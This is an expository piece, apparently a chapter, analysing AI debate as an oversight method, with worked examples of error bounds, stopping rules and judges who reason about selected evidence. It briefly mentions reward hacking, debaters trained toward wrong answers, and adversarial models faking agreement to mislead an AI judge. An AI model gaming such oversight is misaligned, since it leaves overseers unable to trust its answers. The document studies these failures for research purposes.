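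Doubling the constant, so that the bound reads 2L/2^⌊√N⌋, makes the statement true at every length. The original constant also works at every length if the judge starts out thinking that all digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Such a judge's expected distance from a feature's true value is at most half of the range that is still open, so the error is at most half of what the proof allows. With either constant, the error shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/2^√N. The figures in the third column are the ones to use when choosing the length of a short debate.

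### Other rates of decay

Binary digits are themselves features under another name, as Kovařík and Carey point out in a footnote. One of them is worth L/4, two are worth L/8, three are worth L/16, and so on. This list adds up to L, just as L/2, L/4, L/8 does, but it shrinks more slowly. The derivation is the same for both, and it works for any list of caps c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on with a finite total. The debate error after N rounds is at most the sum of the caps on the features left out:

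c_(N+1) + c_(N+2) + c_(N+3) + …

Mathematicians call this sum the tail. The table shows how many rounds it takes to bring the tail below a given share of the total. The judge hears two arguments per round.

| Caps on successive features | Under 10% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 1/2 of the one before | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Same, one binary digit per argument | 17 | 47 | 90 |
| Each is 0.9 of the one before | 22 | 44 | 66 |
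| Each is 0.99 of the one before | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 6 | 61 | 608 |
| Proportional to 1/i | no bound | no bound | no bound |

When each cap is a fixed fraction of the one before, making the target ten times stricter always adds the same number of rounds, about three for a ratio of 1/2 and 22 for a ratio of 0.9. With caps of 1/i², the first feature has 61 percent of the total weight, so a rough answer comes quickly, but every tenfold improvement takes ten times as many rounds. A ratio of 0.99 also gives a valid guarantee, but it is useless in practice, because no human judge would sit through the 918 arguments needed for an error below 1 percent.

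The caps 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the tail is infinite however long the debate runs. Debates under such caps really can fail badly. Suppose the answer is the sum of w_i/i, cut off at 1. Features 1,001 to 3,000 are all 1, the rest are 0, and the judge thinks any 1 is almost impossible. These features add up to about 1.1, so the true answer is 1. But each is worth less than a thousandth, so in ten rounds the honest debater can raise the judge's belief only to about 0.01. Later arguments have to lose importance fast enough that all of them together don't matter much.

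If the number of features is finite, caps of 1/i limit how much the features not yet raised can matter, but the limit depends on that number. With a thousand features, it takes 473 rounds for the remaining caps to fall below 10 percent of the total. With a million, it takes about 237,000. Someone who doesn't know how many features there are can't tell how long the debate has to be.

Numerical analysts have studied the same problem because they want to compute with functions of a huge or infinite number of variables, and need to know how many they can ignore. Kritzer, Pillichshammer and Wasilkowski (2015), in *Very Low Truncation Dimension for High Dimensional Integration Under Modest Error Demand*, proved that if the weights fall fast enough, a fixed number of leading variables is enough to approximate an integral, and that this number is the same for every function that respects the weights.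 In a debate, this corresponds to fixing the number of rounds before seeing the question.

Hinrichs, Kritzer and colleagues (2017), in *Truncation Dimension for Linear Problems on Multivariate Function Spaces*, extended this to other problems and calculated how many variables are needed when the weights are 1/i² or shrink faster. For weights of 1/i² and a permitted error of 0.01, one version of their condition requires 19 variables and another requires 9. The feature debate's condition requires 100 for the same weights and error. The numbers differ because the variables in the numerical work share one budget, so a function that depends on one variable as strongly as the weights allow cannot also depend strongly on the others. In the feature debate, every hidden feature can use its full cap at the same time.

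Forecasts based only on caps for single features may therefore greatly overestimate how long a debate needs to be. If the surveyor knew that the minor items never all fail together, for example, the debate would be shorter even with the same caps. A growth formula from Kritzer and colleagues suggests how large the saving could be. For weights of 1/i², an error target ten times stricter multiplies the number of variables by about 3.2 under the tightest shared budget and by 4.6 under a looser one, compared with 10 with no shared budget, as in the table.

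### What the guarantee depends on

The factor of one half has no special role. Kovařík and Carey chose it for convenient notation, and they write that the point of Proposition 13 is that weights on arguments translate into bounds on the error. The guarantee requires a limit on the tail.

Nobody in the debate needs to know this limit. The debaters see the world and can work out how each feature would change the judge's belief, so a list of caps wouldn't help them play better. The bound holds whenever the caps are true, even if nobody has written them down. People need the caps only to choose how many rounds to hold and to decide afterwards how far to trust the result. Overestimating a cap is safe for these purposes, because it only makes the bound looser.

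Guessing a weight too low is less harmful than it looks, because the debaters don't have to follow the list. Suppose the survey's tenth item, the drains, has an official weight of about 0.001 but can change the score by 0.4. After five rounds, the official weights guarantee an error of at most 0.031. If the debaters revealed only the first five items, the error could reach 0.43. But a debater whose case depends on the drains can reveal them instead of the fifth item, which limits the error to about 0.06. In general, if k features can change the score by more than their official weights, however much more, a debater can use k arguments on those and the rest on the top of the list, and the error is at most L/2^(N−k).

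That protection ends when there are more surprising facts than rounds of debate. In the drug trial, the freezer failure would have had a tiny official weight because it was unlikely. But a cap has to limit how far a fact can move the answer if it turns out to be true, so someone who estimates importance by how often a fact matters will set the cap too low. A short list of important features doesn't protect against dozens of unlikely facts that could each reverse the answer. The theorem doesn't establish whether people can set accurate caps for the questions they care about, which has to be tested empirically.

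A debate can also limit the effect of hidden facts when importance does not decline. Li and colleagues discuss a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in a field support it, with each paper given the same weight. With 99 papers, it would take 90 rounds for the unheard papers to make up less than a tenth of the total. But suppose the claim is false and one debater, Alice, asserts that two-thirds of the papers support it. At most half of the papers support the claim, so Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she named. If her opponent Bob picks one of the named papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that does not support the claim. Ten independent picks would miss all of the misdescribed papers less than 6 percent of the time.

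This works because Alice's claim has a wide margin. Errors in a few papers can't change the verdict, so a false verdict requires many errors, which are easy to find. If she had instead asserted that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, being wrong about one of them would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol of Li and colleagues excludes such cases by making Alice lose if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

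## What does a debate settle when every argument is independent evidence?

The buyer of the surveyed house could limit the effect of unheard facts because everyone knew a cap on each feature's weight. Often nobody knows such a cap. A museum that wants to know whether a painting is genuine collects facts about the canvas, the paint and the past owners, and each fact shifts the odds a little or a lot. Kovařík and Carey's second favorable case covers questions like this, such as which car to buy.

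### An unknown fact and the evidence about it

Let X be the fact being debated, with X = 1 if the painting is genuine and X = 0 if it is a copy. Nobody in the debate can see X, but the debaters see the features, which are statistically related to it. The features must be independent of one another given X. Among genuine paintings, learning that the canvas has the right age must not change the probability of any other feature, and the same must hold among copies.

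The features don't have to be independent while X is unknown, and normally they aren't. A curator who learns that the canvas is the right age will think the painting more likely to be genuine, and will therefore expect to find more of the other signs of a genuine work.

The three committee votes are the opposite case. They are independent at first, but once we know the number of yes votes is odd, any two of them determine the third. Independence given X excludes questions like this, where the facts together mean something that none of them means alone.

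The true answer in this model is the probability of X given every feature:

f(w) = P( X = 1 | all features )

No method that uses only the features can estimate X better on average than f(w), but f(w) can still differ from X. If f(w) is 0.8, one in five paintings with these features is a copy, and a debate with no error answers 0.8 for every such painting. The debate error therefore measures how far the winning answer is from f(w). In an experiment that scores debates against known answers, the error also includes the uncertainty that would remain after the judge had heard everything.

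### How the evidence adds up

Bayes' rule tells the judge to multiply the odds on a claim by a ratio for each new fact. The ratio is the probability of seeing that fact if X = 1, divided by its probability if X = 0. When the features are independent given X, this ratio is the same whatever the judge has already heard. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judge's log-odds after any set of arguments are

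p₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …

Here p₀ is the log-odds of the prior, and each revealed fact contributes

e = ln( P(fact | X = 1) / P(fact | X = 0) )

A positive e favors X = 1 and a negative e favors X = 0. The absolute value of e is the evidence strength.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that became public decades after his death, used this method to estimate whether a man had died of heart failure. The prior odds were 1 to 4. The man died in his bed, which Turing supposed to be true of two-thirds of heart-failure deaths and a quarter of others. His father had died of heart failure, with probabilities of 2/5 and 1/6, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/20. The three ratios are 2.67, 2.4 and 10. In natural logarithms the sum is

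−1.39 + 0.98 + 0.88 + 2.30 = 2.77

which means odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent.

Turing assumed that the three facts were independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who didn't. The second assumption is doubtful, because a man with some other long illness might move his bedroom downstairs and later die in bed, so these two facts would tend to occur together among the other deaths. Someone who added the strengths of both facts would count the illness twice and overstate the case for heart failure.

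Facts that add equally to the log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. An example in *Bayes' rule*, a page on the mathematics website Arbital, starts at 50 percent and adds five independent facts, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 percent. Each fact adds 0.69 to the log-odds, but the first raises the probability by 17 points and the last by 3.

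### Why one answer remains

Suppose Alice argues that the painting is genuine and Bob argues that it is a copy, in a debate of N rounds. Each has facts that support their side, and there are also irrelevant facts with a strength of zero. Let A be the total strength of Alice's N strongest facts and B the total strength of Bob's N strongest facts.

Alice can decide to reveal her N strongest facts, skipping any that Bob has already revealed and using the spare arguments on whatever she likes. By the end, the judge has heard all N of them and N other facts. Those N others can't hurt her by more than B, because B is the most that any N facts can add up to on Bob's side. So Alice can guarantee that the final log-odds are at least

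p₀ + A − B

Bob can use the same plan to guarantee that they are at most p₀ + A − B. Neither plan depends on who speaks first or on anything the opponent does. The two ends of the interval of final beliefs therefore coincide, so by Lemma 8 the only optimal answer is the probability that corresponds to p₀ + A − B. This is Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 12.

With independent evidence, the last-mover advantage disappears along with the interval, because no fact can strengthen, weaken or cancel another. In the drug trial, by contrast, the report of the freezer failure was harmless once the judge knew that the samples had been moved, so each debater had to consider what the other had revealed or might reveal next. Debaters with independent evidence could each hand in a sealed list of N facts, and the judge would reach the same belief as if they had taken turns. They don't need to know the judge's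 prior to choose their facts, although they do need it to choose their answers. The order within each list matters only if the judge may want to stop early.

Under the payoff rule, if both debaters give the single optimal answer, both payoffs are zero whatever the judge believes, so neither has a reason to present good arguments unless people assign them different answers. The optimal answer is still p₀ + A − B converted to a probability, because a debater who gave a different answer would lose the debate that followed.

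### What the judge has not heard

The true answer adds up every fact on both sides, and the judge's final belief adds up only the N strongest on each. Subtracting one from the other gives Kovařík and Carey's formula for the error, measured in log-odds:

true log-odds − judge's log-odds = unheard evidence for X = 1 − unheard evidence for X = 0

The judge's error is the difference in total strength between Alice's unheard evidence and Bob's, so a large amount of unheard evidence causes no error if it is evenly split. If each has facts with a total strength of 30 left over, the judge is exactly right.

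Unheard evidence that favors one side has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1. A judge at log-odds of 4 who should be at 6 assigns a probability of 98.2 percent instead of 99.8 percent. The same gap of 2 has its largest effect between log-odds of −1 and 1, where it separates 27 percent from 73 percent. In general, a gap of g in log-odds causes a debate error of at most g/4. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the unheard evidence on the two sides has to match to within about 0.4 in log-odds, which is less than the strength of a single fact that is twice as likely under one answer as under the other.

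The formula rests on two assumptions besides independence:

- The strengths are bounded and each debater has a strongest set of N facts. If an endless list contains ever stronger facts, no choice of N is the best. Bounded strengths of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on cause the same trouble, since they have a limit of 1 but no largest member.
- The total evidence is infinite on at most one side. Otherwise the true log-odds would be infinity minus infinity, which has no value. If only Bob's total is infinite, the true answer is simply 0.

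The second assumption is less restrictive than it seems. Kovařík and Carey also assume discrete probabilities, so the possible worlds can be listed and each has a positive probability. Each world must then have a positive probability under X = 1 or under X = 0. Suppose a world has probability q > 0 under X = 1. Under independence, q is the product of the probabilities of the world's separate facts under X = 1. A fact that speaks against X = 1 has a strength of at most the negative logarithm of its probability under X = 1, so all the evidence against X = 1 adds up to at most −ln q, which is finite. If the world instead has a positive probability under X = 0, the same reasoning shows that the evidence against X = 0 is finite.

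### Three strong facts against forty weak ones

The museum starts with even odds that the painting is genuine, so p₀ is 0. Alice has three facts: the canvas has the right date, a dealer's stamp is on the back, and an old inventory lists a picture of this subject. Each is true of 90 percent of genuine paintings and about a third of copies, so each has a strength of 1.0.

Bob has X-rays of forty small patches of the painting. This artist often changed his mind, and about 18 percent of such patches in his genuine works show a correction under the surface. Copyists had nothing to correct, so the rate in copies is about 1 in 1,000. None of Bob's forty patches shows a correction. Each clean patch is 1.2 times as likely in a copy as in a genuine work, which gives it a strength of 0.2.

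All the evidence adds up to log-odds of 3 × 1.0 − 40 × 0.2 = −5, so the true answer is a probability of 0.7 percent. Alice runs out of useful facts after three rounds and then stalls with irrelevant ones, while Bob keeps revealing one clean patch per round.

| Rounds | Judge's log-odds | Judge's belief that it is genuine | Alice's unheard evidence | Bob's unheard evidence | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
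| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | +0.8 | 69% | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 92% | 0 | 7.4 | 0.91 |
| 10 | +1.0 | 73% | 0 | 6.0 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 5.0 | 0.49 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 27% | 0 | 4.0 | 0.26 |
| 40 | −5.0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0, Alice wins any debate of up to fourteen rounds, a fifteen-round debate is a tie, and Bob wins any longer debate. A debate shorter than fifteen rounds leaves the judge further from the truth than no debate would, and the judge returns to the starting point only after fifteen rounds, or thirty arguments.

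The error also grows in the second and third rounds before it shrinks, because the strongest facts come first and are all Alice's. With known importance weights, by contrast, each extra round halves a guaranteed bound on the error.

The result is just as bad for an honest debater. In a three-round debate, the only optimal answer is 92 percent. If Bob gives the true answer of 0.7 percent and Alice says 92, Bob loses by 0.91 on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1, so training on this reward would teach him to say 92 percent.

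About one copy in thirty has all three of Alice's facts and forty clean patches, as in the example, because a copy nearly always has clean patches and only the three strong facts are misleading. Longer debates can fail in the same way. If Alice has twenty facts of strength 1.0 and Bob has two hundred of strength 0.2, the judge's log-odds after twenty rounds are +16, while the true value is −20. For any number of rounds, there are questions with independent evidence on which the error is nearly 1.

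Two features of the rules make Bob's position harder than necessary. The first is that Alice may stall by revealing irrelevant facts. If the list contained none, she would have to reveal clean patches herself from the fourth round on, and the judge would be back at 50 percent after nine rounds instead of fifteen.

The other is the size of an argument. Strengths add, so a single statement that all forty patches are clean would have a strength of 8.0. If Bob could make it, the judge would end a one-round debate at log-odds of −7, which is almost exactly right. But a feature debate allows only claims about single features. The outcome of a short debate therefore depends partly on how the rules divide the evidence, even though that division has no bearing on whether the painting is genuine.

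### When every fact is equally strong

Questionnaires answered by separate people fit the independence condition especially well, but a debate about them can be useless for a long time. Suppose 99 people answer a yes/no question, each is right with a probability of 2/3, and 66 say yes while 33 say no. Each answer has a strength of 0.69, so the surplus of 33 yes answers makes "yes" practically certain.

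In the debate, each debater reveals one supporter per round, and the two cancel. The judge stays at 50 percent for 33 rounds, or 66 arguments, until Bob runs out of people who said no. The judge would have done better with ten respondents picked at random, since most of the ten would have said yes in about four out of five such samples.

If the survey went on forever with the same proportions, the true answer would be 1 and the judge would stay at 50 percent however long the debate lasted. Both sides would then have infinite evidence, which the model excludes. (Any particular endless list of answers has a probability of zero, so the discrete setting excludes it as well.)

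*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) starts with a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. The politician has time to hear four historical examples from each of two economists who want opposite conclusions. Of forty known increases, 32 support one economist and eight support the other. The politician can check that all the examples are true and still learn nothing, because each economist was certain to have four.

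The proposed remedy is to measure how much choice each economist has. The politician might announce beforehand that examples from countries with seven letters in their names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that qualifies. If one example in ten qualifies, the economist with 32 examples has at least one that does 97 percent of the time, and the economist with eight does 57 percent of the time.

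A more elaborate version randomly picks a small share of all possible sets of four examples to prefer, and randomly decides in advance which economist wins when both present a preferred set. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets, and the other can make 70. Heckett and Conitzer prove that such a rule can identify the better-supported economist at least 99.99 percent of the time if each economist knows which examples the other has. For economists who don't know this, they have the politician rank all the possible sets in a random order and pick whoever presents the higher-ranked one. The economist with eight examples then wins only if one of those 70 sets outranks all 35,960 of the other's, which happens about one time in 500.

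These rules fall outside the feature debate, whose judge ignores that somebody chose the evidence. They also detect which side has more examples, which is the better-supported side only when the examples are about equally strong. In the painting example, counting three facts against forty would correctly favor Bob. If Alice's three facts each had a strength of 2.0 and Bob had only twenty clean patches, the totals would be 6 against 4 and the painting would probably be genuine, but a count would still favor Bob.

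### Stable and wrong

With independent evidence, optimal debaters reach the same answer whoever speaks first, so the result is reproducible but reversing the order can never expose an error. The three-round debate about the painting ends at 92 percent in both orders, with an error of 0.91.

A guarantee about the truth needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the strength of the unheard evidence. The caps used for the surveyor's score would provide that limit if they applied to evidence strength. With a cap of L/2^i on fact i, the judge's log-odds after N rounds are within L/2^N of the true value, and the debate error is at most a quarter of that. No useful cap of this kind fits the forty clean patches, because the fortieth is as strong as the first.

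## When can the judge stop, and what is guaranteed at that point?

After three rounds, the museum's judge gives the painting a 92 percent probability of being genuine. More arguments might change who wins the debate, and they might also bring the judge's belief closer to the truth. These are separate effects, because a judge can be certain that the remaining rounds won't change the winner and still know almost nothing about the truth.

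### Can the remaining rounds change the winner?

For independent evidence, Kovařík and Carey give a rule for ending a debate early. It assumes that each debater reveals the strongest facts first, so that no later fact from the same debater can be stronger than the latest one. Suppose the plan is for N rounds and the judge has heard n. Each debater has N − n arguments left, so a debater whose latest fact had strength s can add at most (N − n) × s. The opponent's remaining arguments can't help that debater, since the opponent can always stall. The final log-odds must therefore lie between

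current log-odds − (N − n) × Bob's latest strength

and

current log-odds + (N − n) × Alice's latest strength

The dividing line between winning and losing is the midpoint between the two answers. If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0, the line is at 50 percent, or log-odds of 0. The judge can stop as soon as the whole range is on one side of that line.

Suppose the museum has planned ten rounds. After one round the judge's log-odds are +0.8, and Bob, whose clean patches have a strength of 0.2 each, could still gain 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. After two rounds Alice leads by 1.6 and Bob could still gain 1.6, enough to tie. After three rounds she leads by 2.4 and he could gain only 1.4. The judge can now skip the last fourteen arguments, because Alice would win the ten-round debate anyway.

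She would win it with the wrong answer, since all the evidence together gives a probability of 0.7 percent that the painting is genuine. The stopping rule gives the same verdict as the planned debate, even when that verdict is wrong. If the museum had planned twenty rounds, the judge could not have stopped until the sixteenth, and Bob would have won.

The debaters' answers also affect how soon the judge can stop. Suppose Alice had answered 0.9 and Bob 0.6, which puts the dividing line at 0.75, or log-odds of 1.1. After three rounds the judge's belief of 0.92 is much closer to Alice's answer, but Bob can still bring the log-odds down to 1.0, so the debate has to continue. After ten rounds the belief is 0.73 and Bob wins.

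Without independence, the rule can stop a debate just before the decisive fact. In a three-round debate about whether the committee cast an odd number of yes votes, one debater can reveal all three votes. But the first two don't change the judge's estimate, so their strength is zero. A judge who applied the rule after the first round would conclude that neither debater had any evidence left that would change its estimate, and stop with that estimate at 50 percent.

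### How far away can the truth be?

The planned number of rounds limits what the judge will hear, but the true answer depends on everything the judge won't hear as well. To limit that, someone has to know how many features matter. Call this number K. Every relevant fact the judge hasn't heard favors one side, and it can't be stronger than that side's latest argument. The true log-odds therefore lie between

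current log-odds − (unheard relevant facts) × Bob's latest strength

and

current log-odds + (unheard relevant facts) × Alice's latest strength

For the painting, K is 43. After three rounds the judge has heard six relevant facts and 37 remain, so the true log-odds are between 2.4 − 37 × 0.2 = −5.0 and 2.4 + 37 × 1.0 = +39.4. This range runs from almost certainly a copy to almost certainly genuine. The true value is −5.0, the bottom of the range, because all 37 unheard facts are clean patches, each exactly as strong as the last one Bob showed.

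Kovařík and Carey state a simpler bound, which uses the larger of the two latest strengths in both directions and takes the number of unheard facts to be K − 2N. Using the larger strength makes the range wider than necessary, here −34.6 to +39.4. The count is a worse problem because it treats every argument as relevant. After ten rounds the judge is at +1.0, and by the published formula the truth is at most 23 × 0.2 = 4.6 away, but the actual distance is 6.0. Seven of Alice's ten arguments were irrelevant, so 30 relevant facts remain instead of 23, and 30 × 0.2 gives the correct figure. The judge can make this correction during the debate, since an irrelevant fact does not change the judge's belief.

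| Rounds | Judge's log-odds | Relevant facts unheard | Range of the true log-odds | Range of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.4 | 37 | −5.0 to +39.4 | 0.7% to 100% |
| 4 | +2.2 | 36 | −5.0 to +2.2 | 0.7% to 90% |
| 10 | +1.0 | 30 | −5.0 to +1.0 | 0.7% to 73% |
| 16 | −0.2 | 24 | −5.0 to −0.2 | 0.7% to 45% |
| 40 | −5.0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0.7% |

The top of the range drops in the fourth round because Alice reveals something irrelevant. If she shows her strongest facts first, this means she has no helpful facts left. She is still ahead, so the verdict could still change. In the sixteenth round she falls behind with nothing left that could help her, and from then on the verdict matches the true answer.

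That last step doesn't depend on K. Whenever the debater who is behind starts to stall, all the unheard evidence favors the leader, so neither a longer debate nor seeing all the evidence could reverse the verdict. In the survey where 66 people said yes and 33 said no, this happens in round 34, when one debater presents another "yes" and the other presents an irrelevant fact. The judge's belief in "yes" is only 67 percent at that point, but the judge can stop and be sure that most of the evidence favors "yes".

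### Why would a debater open with the strongest argument?

All these bounds fail if a debater is saving strong facts for later. This can happen in a debate of fixed length, because debaters have no reason to present their strongest facts first.

Early stopping can give debaters a reason to show their strongest facts first, as long as the reward depends only on who wins. If Alice always shows her strongest remaining fact, the judge will stop in Bob's favor only when she cannot catch up, whatever order Bob uses, so she never loses a debate she would have won at full length. The same holds for Bob if he does this. Since only one of them can win, neither can gain by switching to a different order.

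A debater who saves a strong argument for later can lose a winnable debate. Suppose Bob also has a fact of strength 3.0, perhaps a dated receipt for the copy, and saves it for the tenth round. After three rounds the judge sees Alice ahead by 2.4 and Bob making arguments of strength 0.2, so the judge stops and Alice wins. If Bob had opened with the receipt, he would have been ahead from the first round, and the judge would have stopped in his favor after the fourth, when Alice ran out of arguments.

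The incentive is weaker under Kovařík and Carey's payoff rule, which depends on how far the final belief is from each answer. Bob loses 0.83 if the debate stops after three rounds but 0.46 if it runs for ten, so he wants to prolong a losing debate. He can sometimes do this by saving a stronger fact for the round in which the judge would otherwise stop, because the stopping rule multiplies the strength of the latest argument by the number of rounds left. A judge can prevent this tactic by using the debater's weakest argument so far instead of the latest one, but it is simpler to reward only the win.

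A judge who draws conclusions from timing may give debaters other reasons to wait. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) analyzes a single sender who can disclose evidence at any time, but whose evidence goes out of date. If the receiver can't see how old the evidence is, and is already optimistic enough relative to the sender's impatience, every equilibrium includes some delay in disclosing good evidence. This doesn't affect the argument above, because a selection-naive judge doesn't think about timing, but debaters may not go strongest-first with a more suspicious judge.

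### Stopping when the debate seems settled

Judges outside the model usually don't know K or the strength of the next argument, so they stop when they feel sure enough. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges chose when to end debates about short stories that only the debaters had read. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under this score, a well-calibrated judge should be about 99.4 percent sure before turning down a round that would definitely settle the question.

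Judges who reached the wrong verdict often stopped too soon. Of about 25 wrong verdicts in 154 debates, a quarter (roughly six) came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8 percent (roughly two) came immediately after the judge had a change of mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind.

This gives a debater time to expose a false claim or a misleading quotation, but it can't make up for a lot of evidence the judge hasn't heard. In the painting debate, a second round would have raised the error from 0.68 to 0.83.

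This experiment did not penalize debaters for extra rounds. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose would have had a reason to lose quickly by arguing badly, which would mislead a judge who uses the latest argument to infer what is left. By contrast, *The war of information* models political campaigns in which both parties pay for the information they provide, and the campaign ends when both have quit. Voters in that model can benefit when the party with the advantage has a higher cost.

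AI judges have also had to decide when to stop. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) instructed an AI judge to finish in as few rounds as possible without losing much accuracy, and to explain what was missing whenever it asked for another round. How much a further turn helps also depends on the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied AI systems that learn from an AI judge's ratings. In that study, a deliberately weakened judge that saw the first debater's reply to its critic was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without the reply.

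Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a well-known stopping rule in statistics, seems well suited to independent evidence. It adds up the same log-ratios that measure evidence strength and stops when the total crosses a boundary. Boundaries at about +2.94 and −2.94 keep both kinds of error below 5 percent. But those error rates assume that each observation arrives regardless of which side it helps, whereas debaters choose what the judge sees. If Alice had a fourth fact of strength 1.0, the total after four rounds would be +3.2 and the test would stop in her favor, although all the evidence would total −4.0.

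*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applied Wald's test to discussions in which three AI models tried to agree on an answer. After each round, an AI judge scored how closely their positions matched. The test compared these scores with scores from 40 similar earlier discussions, some of which had reached the right answer. On school arithmetic problems, 98 percent of the discussions ended after one round, using about four model calls instead of the fifteen in a fixed five-round debate. Accuracy was 97 percent, compared with 99 percent for the fixed debate, a difference small enough to be chance.

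On multiple-choice exam questions, the earlier groups had an average agreement score of 0.93 when they were right and 0.95 when they were wrong. Agreement was therefore no guide to correctness, and the test ran to its limit of eight rounds on almost every question. This is better than stopping early with false confidence, and it happened because the signal was first checked against known answers. However, the models were cooperating, and Morandi notes that an adversarial model might produce convincing agreement on a wrong answer.

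### When each side's arguments also lose strength

Kovařík and Carey treat shrinking importance and independent evidence separately, but a question can have both. Suppose the evidence is independent and, when each side's facts are ranked by strength, each is at most half as strong as the one before. A side whose latest fact had strength s then has at most

s/2 + s/4 + s/8 + … = s

left. The true log-odds are therefore no lower than the current log-odds minus Bob's latest strength, and no higher than the current log-odds plus Alice's.

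In a new example, the debate starts at even odds. Alice's first three facts have strengths of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and Bob's have strengths of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Rounds | Judge's log-odds | Judge's belief | Range of the true log-odds | Range of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 65% | −0.40 to 2.20 | 40% to 90% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 71% | 0.40 to 1.70 | 60% to 85% |
| 3 | 1.05 | 74% | 0.80 to 1.45 | 69% to 81% |

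After three rounds, the judge's belief is at most 7 percentage points from the true answer. This holds even if the judge doesn't know K and infinitely many facts remain unheard. Any belief the judge could reach by continuing is also within 7 points of the current one. If the answers are 1 and 0, the judge can stop after two rounds, because by then further rounds can't change the winner, and the winner is on the right side of 50 percent.

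The range shrinks by at least half each round, and the debate error is at most a quarter of the larger of the two latest strengths. Starting from 1.6, seven rounds guarantee an error below 1 percent. The bound is looser if the strengths decline more slowly. If each fact can be up to 0.9 times as strong as the one before, a side may have nine times its latest strength left, and at 0.99 it may have 99 times.

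The judge can see whether the strengths have halved so far, but not whether they will keep halving. If Bob's fact of strength 0.25 were followed by forty clean patches of 0.2, the first three rounds would look the same, but the true log-odds would be at most 0.4 − 6.95 = −6.55, a probability of about 0.1 percent. So someone has to know in advance that neither side has a long list of weak facts.

The table compares the three cases when debaters play optimally and put their strongest arguments first.

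| Case | What people must know beforehand | What this bounds | Does it matter who speaks first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known importance weights | A cap on how much each feature can change the answer, with a finite total | The debate error, by the total of the caps on the features left out (L/2^N if the caps halve) | Slightly. The two orders can end at most twice that bound apart |
| Independent evidence | That the features are independent once the fact in question is fixed, and how likely each is under either answer | The winner of the planned debate. The distance from the truth only if people also know the number of relevant features, K | No |
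| Independent evidence with strengths that at least halve | The same, plus the fact that each side's strengths at least halve all the way down | The distance from the truth, by each side's latest strength in log-odds | No |

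## What if the judge knows that the debaters chose what to show?

After three rounds, the museum's judge has heard three strong facts from Alice and three weak ones from Bob, and takes all six at face value. A more careful judge would wonder why Alice chose to mention a dealer's stamp when there are forty X-rays. Economists have studied judges who reason this way since the early 1980s, in models where an interested party, like a debater in a feature debate, can hide evidence but can't forge it.

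### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose a car has a quality from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the seller can prove the number or keep quiet. If buyers treated a silent seller's car as average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would prove it. The silent cars would then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would prove theirs too. The silent cars would now average 2, so the sellers with a 3 would follow, and then those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers are right to assume the worst about a silent seller's car. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling.

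The same reasoning removes several errors from the earlier debates. In the debate over four references, Bob used his last argument on the length of the application, and the selection-naive judge stayed at 0.5. A skeptical judge knows that Bob has two arguments and needs only two missing recommendations to refute "at least three". Since he showed only one, the judge correctly concludes that there is no second and that referee 3 recommended the candidate. The same inference gives the right answer in all sixteen worlds. In the bridge debate, an opponent who talks about paintwork has no failed inspection to show, so the judge can conclude after one round that all ten passed, and the error falls from 0.99 to zero.

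Even in the painting example, the judge reaches the right answer after one round. An X-ray patch with a correction is about 180 times as likely in a genuine work as in a copy, so its evidence strength would be 5.2, far more than the 1.0 of Alice's best fact. When she shows the canvas instead, the judge can infer that all forty patches are clean. Bob would rather report a missing stamp or a missing inventory entry, each with a strength of about 1.9, than a clean patch with a strength of 0.2. When he shows a clean patch, the judge can infer that the stamp and the entry are both there. The judge now knows all 43 facts from two arguments and arrives at the true log-odds of −5.

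These inferences work only if the judge knows which facts exist, how strong each would be, and that the debaters have seen them all. If nobody had X-rayed the painting, the judge could infer nothing from Alice's silence about corrections. A real debater who says nothing about a fact may not know it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition can replace the judge's skepticism if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because some party will always want to show a fact that would correct the judge. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 uses the same logic but also considers the number of arguments, and shows that the naive judge gets the right answer as long as each debater has room for every relevant fact.

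### Why a cap on arguments weakens skepticism

The judge can learn from what a debater leaves out only if the debater had room to show it. If the painting were genuine and seven patches had corrections, Alice would show one of them in a one-round debate. The judge could then infer only that at least one of the forty patches has a correction. A copy has forty chances to produce one by accident, so this adds 3.2 to the log-odds that the painting is genuine, instead of 5.2. Even after correcting for selection, the judge doesn't know about the other six corrections.

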